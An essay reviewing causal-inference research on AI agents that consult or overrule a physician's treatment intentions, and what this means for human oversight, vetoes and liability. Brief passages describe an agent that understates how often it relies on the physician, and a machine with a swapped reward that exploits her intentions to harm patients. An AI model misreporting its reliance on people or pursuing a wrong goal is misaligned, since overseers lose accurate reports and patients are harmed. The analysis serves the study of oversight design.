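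Zhang and Bareinboim's main assumption is that each person can go through a given causal process only once. A researcher can record which drug a doctor intended for a patient and how the patient fared on another drug, but not also how the same patient would have fared on the intended drug. The counterfactual agent needs only the data that the researcher can record.

Raghavan and Bareinboim also show that other information can sometimes be useful alongside the human's intention. In one simulation, Alice chooses each evening whether to use a social network on her computer or her phone, and she succeeds if she stays within her daily time limit. The company uses information about her mood to select advertisements.

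Alice succeeds 65% of the time if she follows her inclination, 70% if she picks a device at random, and 75% if she takes her inclination into account. She can reach 80% by noting her inclination, logging in briefly to see which advertisement appears, and then choosing a device. She learns something about her own state from the advertisement that she can't learn from her inclination alone.

The number of such options grows quickly, and testing them all would take a long time. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) discard redundant or inferior options before learning begins, using the causal diagram and a list of what the experimenter can physically do. Their method always keeps at least one of the best options.

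### Rationing the human's advice

A counterfactual agent needs the physician to examine every patient and reach a decision, so it saves little of her time. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore propose a hybrid agent, which decides at each step whether to consult her. It chooses x based on both s and x′ if it consults her, and on s alone otherwise. It may consult her for at most a share δ of the time, where δ is between 0 and 1 and later steps count for less because of discounting.

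To find the best policy, they use a set of unknowns for how often, after discounting, the agent meets each pair (s, x′), consults or doesn't, and executes each action. They maximise total reward subject to the rules of the MDP and three further constraints:

- The agent spends at most a share δ of its discounted time consulting.
- When it doesn't consult, its choice of action doesn't depend on x′.
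- Its decision whether to consult doesn't depend on x′ either.

Without the third constraint, the agent could understate how often it relies on the physician's intention. It could withhold the drug by default and "consult" her only when she was about to withhold it too, then give the drug. It would pick the better treatment every time while officially consulting her about only half of the patients, even though it would have to know her intention in every case.

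The last two constraints involve ratios of unknowns, so the problem is no longer a linear program, which computers can solve easily. Zhang and Bareinboim use methods for polynomial problems, which take more computation. This seems unnecessary for an MDPUC. One can split each step in two, so that the agent first sees s and decides whether to ask, and sees x′ only if it has asked. An intention the agent never saw doesn't matter later, because the future depends only on the next state and fresh hidden factors. The problem is then an ordinary MDP with a limit on one action, which a linear program can solve.

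Experiment 3 applies the hybrid agent to the medical example.

| Limit δ | Cumulative reward (units of 10,000) | Share of the possible gain | Share of time consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (autonomous) | 1.2162 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.3023 | 11% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.558 | 46% | about 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.8736 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 (counterfactual) | 1.965 | 100% | 100% |

*The third column is calculated from the rewards.*

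The agent consulted the physician 12% of the time with a limit of 0.1 and 34% of the time with a limit of 0.3. Both figures exceed their limits, possibly because the limits apply to discounted time, but Zhang and Bareinboim don't discuss this.

The gain is roughly proportional to δ because the physician's advice is equally useful at both steroid levels, so the agent has no especially valuable moments to save its questions for.

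In other problems, the agent may be able to ask more selectively. Stensrud and colleagues divide patients into those who do better with one treatment whatever the doctor intends, those who do better with the doctor's choice, and those who do better with the opposite. For a single decision, the agent never needs to ask about the first group. If that group makes up 90% of patients and the agent can recognise them from their records, a limit of δ = 0.1 is enough to get the full benefit of the doctor's advice.

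## What the result implies for human oversight

A hospital might keep a physician in the loop because she knows something the machine doesn't, or because it wants someone who can refuse what the machine proposes. Zhang and Bareinboim's theorems address only the first reason. In their medical example, the counterfactual agent needs the physician's intention but overrules her at every visit, so she has no power over what happens to the patient.

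A person can be good at informing a machine's decisions but bad at overruling them. A physician who always intends the wrong treatment is useful to a machine that can reverse her choice, but giving her authority over the machine does harm. Suppose she can veto the machine's reversals and does so for a random share v of them. At a low steroid level, the average health score is then 0.85 − 0.6v. If she vetoes more than half of the reversals, patients do worse than they would with a machine that ignored her.

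In this example a veto can only do harm, because the machine already picks the better treatment every time. The example assumes that the machine has the right goal and a correct model of the world, which rules out the failures a veto is meant to guard against.

### What the model takes for granted

Zhang and Bareinboim assume that the human and the machine share the same reward. Their model therefore can't represent a machine with the wrong goal, and the possibility of such a machine is one of the main reasons for wanting a human who can refuse. Corollary 6 guarantees only that seeing the human's intention never lowers the most the machine can achieve by its own reward. If that reward is wrong, extra information can make the machine more harmful.

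Suppose a programmer swaps the codes for "healthy" and "not healthy", so that the machine tries to make patients ill. If it has no access to the physician's intentions, it can do little damage, since both treatments average 0.55 at a low steroid level. If it has access, it always chooses the treatment she intends, and the average falls to 0.25. Her veto would not protect patients, because the machine would propose what she already intended to do.

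One could reply that the hidden factor u can include the patient's wishes. The physician knows what the patient wants, and the machine can learn some of this from her intention. That helps when the machine is unsure what would be good for a particular patient, but the machine still needs the right rule for scoring each possibility.

The machine must also have a correct model of what each treatment does, and a model learned from hospital records can be misleading. In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) used three intensive-care databases to estimate how mechanical ventilation affects deaths in hospital, adjusting for age, sex, severity of illness and other measurements. In all three, ventilation appeared to increase deaths among the patients who received it. Plečko and colleagues consider this almost certain evidence of unobserved confounding,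 because doctors usually have a reason to ventilate a patient. A machine that acted on the estimate would withhold ventilators from people who need them.

Counterfactual randomization would avoid the bias, but nobody could ethically assign ventilators at random to patients who clearly need them. When such an experiment is impossible, a doctor who can refuse the system's recommendations is a safeguard against a bad model.

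In the model, the physician's habits follow a fixed rule, but real people adapt. If she improves until she is always right and the machine keeps reversing her choices, the average score falls from 0.85 to 0.25 at a low steroid level and from 0.75 to 0.15 at a high one. The same happens if her judgement stays bad but she trusts it and learns to get her way by stating the opposite of what she wants.

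A machine that monitors its results would soon detect the change. In ten visits at a low steroid level, it should record about 8.5 healthy scores before the change and 2.5 after it. An alarm that goes off at five or fewer healthy scores would miss the change about 2% of the time and give a false alarm about 1% of the time. But ten visits under the wrong policy would produce about six fewer healthy scores. The alarm also wouldn't identify the cause, since the patients might just be sicker than before.

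The machine can find out by continuing to randomise, occasionally doing what the physician intends. If it does so at 5% of visits, it loses 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 healthy scores per visit for as long as her old habits last.

The model also assumes that the physician forms her intention without seeing the machine's advice. If she copies that advice, her intention gives the machine no new information. If she copies it with probability c and otherwise follows her usual rule, the best average score at a low steroid level is 0.85 − 0.3c, so copying half the time halves the gain.

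People do seem to be influenced in this way. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. Participants received support from a supposed AI system either before or after making their own judgments, and incorrect support affected their decisions. A hospital can record the physician's intention before showing her the machine's recommendation, but this may not be enough if she has worked with the machine for years and can guess the recommendation.

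The comparison between the two agents doesn't account for the physician's time. The hybrid agent limits how often the machine may consult her, but doesn't penalize each consultation. In the medical example, knowing her intention raises the healthy score by about 0.3 per visit, so asking for it is worthwhile only if that gain outweighs the time she spends and any delay.

### Replacing the physician with data

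If the physician only supplies information, better records might supply it instead. The table shows the best average health score the machine can achieve at a single visit, depending on what data it has besides the steroid level.

| What else the machine sees | Low steroid level | High steroid level |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Mood | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Wealth | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Mood and wealth | 0.85 | 0.75 |
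| The physician's intention | 0.85 | 0.75 |

*Calculated from Zhang and Bareinboim's probabilities.*

If a hospital records both mood and wealth, an autonomous agent can replace the physician without loss. Recording mood alone does not help, because the better treatment depends on whether mood and wealth match. A hospital that tested new variables one at a time might therefore wrongly conclude that mood was irrelevant.

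The hospital withholds each patient's mood and wealth from the machine to protect privacy, but the machine only needs to be told whether the two values match. A form could state this without revealing either value, since all four combinations are equally common. The physician's intention and the steroid level together reveal the same thing, so consulting her protects privacy no better than the form would.

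Once the machine can observe everything that influences the physician, Theorem 7 applies and her intention adds nothing. In practice, it is hard to know what to record. She may be acting on an impression that she can't put into words, and her intention may then be the only available evidence of it.

### Do real experts hold useful hidden information?

Plečko and colleagues propose a way to find out what experts know that the records omit. They suggest showing a doctor two patients who look alike in the records and asking her why only one received the treatment. She then has to name something outside the records. Asking her to list every unrecorded influence on her decisions is unlikely to work well.

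Exact matches are rare when the records contain many measurements. The researchers can instead pair patients whose records make treatment equally likely, or choose pairs in which the treated patient looks less ill on every recorded measure. Plečko and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the treated patient in such a pair will tend to have higher values of the hidden factors. One condition is that higher values never make treatment less likely. Another is that, among patients with the same records, hidden signs of illness tend to occur together. In a partly simulated test with ten known hidden factors, all their strategies for choosing pairs worked better than random pairing.

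They then applied the method to real data on mechanical ventilation, using clinical notes as a proxy for physicians' knowledge instead of questioning physicians. They trained a language model to predict ventilation from the notes and measurements, and selected 2,000 pairs of patients. For each medical concept that appeared only in the treated patient's notes, they deleted every mention and checked whether the predicted probability of ventilation fell by more than one percentage point.

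Plečko and colleagues consider 17 of the 20 most frequently found concepts to be clinically plausible confounders, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. But adjusting for these 17 made no statistically significant difference to the apparent harm from ventilation. They suspect the notes are too incomplete, since even highly relevant conditions appear in only a minority of patients' notes. Doctors may also have relied on cues they never wrote down.

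Even a complete list of confounders wouldn't show that the hospital needs its doctors. A machine that can read the notes can use any confounders recorded there without consulting anyone. And by the gain formula, hidden information is useful only if it changes which treatment is best.

Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, assume that experts may have hidden information and ask when to leave a case to them. Their system learns both how to choose treatments and whether to give each case to the machine or a human. Whoever gets the case decides it, so the human has real authority over her share of cases.

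In their toy example, with the signs reversed so that higher scores are better, half of the cases score 2 with treatment and 0 without it. The other half score 0 with treatment and 1 without it. A human who picks the better option 80% of the time averages 1.2, while treating everyone averages 1.0. But the treated cases in the human's records average 1.6, because she tends to treat those who benefit. If that 1.6 were used to predict the result of treating everyone, a machine that did so would appear to be better than the human but would actually do worse.

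Gao and Yin guard against this by setting a limit, Γ, on how strongly hidden factors could have influenced the human. The true odds that she treats someone can differ from the odds predicted from the records by at most a factor of Γ. The system assumes the worst case within that limit. In the toy example, the correct value of Γ is 4, and treating everyone gives an average outcome of 1.0 in the worst case, so the system leaves the decisions to the human.

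Gao and Yin tested the system on data about real loan applicants and stroke patients. When Γ was set correctly, it did better than methods that ignored confounding or left humans out. But they simulated the loan officers and physicians, and decided how much hidden information each had. They also used real responses from five people who had labelled sentences as scientific or not, but created the confounding by deleting cases with particular outcomes. These experiments test a way of using hidden information, but they can't measure how much of it real experts have.

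Deferral also wastes some of the information that a counterfactual agent could use. Gao and Yin's system gives a case to the human only if she is expected to do better than the machine, after allowing for the cost of her time. The physician in the medical example does worse than a machine that ignores her, so she would never get a case, and the hospital would miss the gains from reversing her choices.

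Where it is ethical, counterfactual randomization could measure the value of doctors' hidden information directly.

### Why higher accuracy doesn't settle the question

AI can now diagnose difficult simulated cases much more accurately than physicians, but that alone may not mean physicians are no longer needed. The most recent example is MAI-DxO, the system in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

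In the benchmark described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the physician and the AI start with the same description of the patient, typically two or three sentences long. They can then ask questions and order tests, and a language model with access to the full case file supplies the answers. If the file doesn't contain a result, the model invents one that fits the case.

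In the benchmark, neither the physician nor the AI meets the patient, so the physician can't learn anything about the case that the AI couldn't also learn by asking. The benchmark therefore leaves out the information only the human has, which is what makes the human useful in Zhang and Bareinboim's model.

The scores leave open whether physicians' answers are useful, even within the benchmark. MAI-DxO gets 17% of the complex cases wrong. If physicians are right in 36% of those, their answers could correct the diagnosis in about 6% of all cases, as long as somebody knew when to believe them. If they are right only when MAI-DxO is also right, their answers add nothing. A second opinion based on the same evidence might help a system that makes mistakes, though it wouldn't help an ideal reasoner.

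Microsoft is planning a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. If the physicians examine the patients themselves, the study could show whether they know something useful that the AI doesn't. This is easier to test for diagnosis than for treatment, because a diagnosis doesn't change which illness the patient has. The researchers can therefore score both answers for every patient and check whether combining them does better than the AI alone.

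### When the human has the last word

Experiments on human authority test whether people improve a machine's decisions when they can change them. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, ran one online in 2021 with 292 participants. Participants predicted American students' maths test results from short profiles and received estimates from either a statistical model or another person. Some had to accept the estimates, while others could adjust them.

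The adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Participants were also less likely to adjust the estimates with the largest errors, and changed them by less when they did. But they had only the student profiles that the model used. Experts with additional information might do better.

Human authority can also be valuable for reasons other than average accuracy. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on preventing harm, and discusses a fatal 2018 crash involving a self-driving Uber car. The human driver had the authority to take over at any time, but had been looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash, and the car gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before it hit a pedestrian. The driver had almost no time to act on the warning, but still bore the legal liability.

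Chiodo and colleagues classify human-in-the-loop systems by the number of "real queries" they make, meaning questions to the human whose answers can change the result. If there are none, the human can only stop the machine. If there is one, at the end, the human's answer is the final decision. If there are more, the human and the machine work through the problem together, which Chiodo and colleagues consider most promising for safety.

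Over a series of visits, the counterfactual agent makes many real queries, because each of the physician's intentions can change the treatment. Yet the physician can't stop the machine or make the final decision, so the number of real queries measures her influence rather than her control. Chiodo and colleagues recognise this danger and warn about machines that ignore people's answers or, even worse, invert them, although inverting the physician's answers is the best policy in the medical example.

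Zhang and Bareinboim also describe a trade-off between explaining decisions and assigning responsibility. More exchanges between human and machine make the process easier to follow but make it harder to tell whose contribution caused a bad result. They call this trade-off unavoidable, which seems too strong for the medical example. The machine's policy there is a table with four rows, so if the hospital logs the steroid level, the intention and the treatment, anyone can look up what the machine would have done had the physician intended something else.

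It is still not obvious whom to blame. Suppose the machine gives the drug because the physician intends to withhold it, and the patient comes to harm. She opposed the treatment and couldn't prevent it, so holding her liable would make her the kind of scapegoat that Chiodo and colleagues want the law to avoid. The hospital and the machine's designers chose to reverse her decisions, so they should answer for the result.

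Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. A physician whose intentions are only an input to the system's calculations would hardly count as overseeing it. But the physician who provides the information doesn't also need to have authority over the system, so the hospital could keep consulting her and give the veto to a colleague with better judgement.
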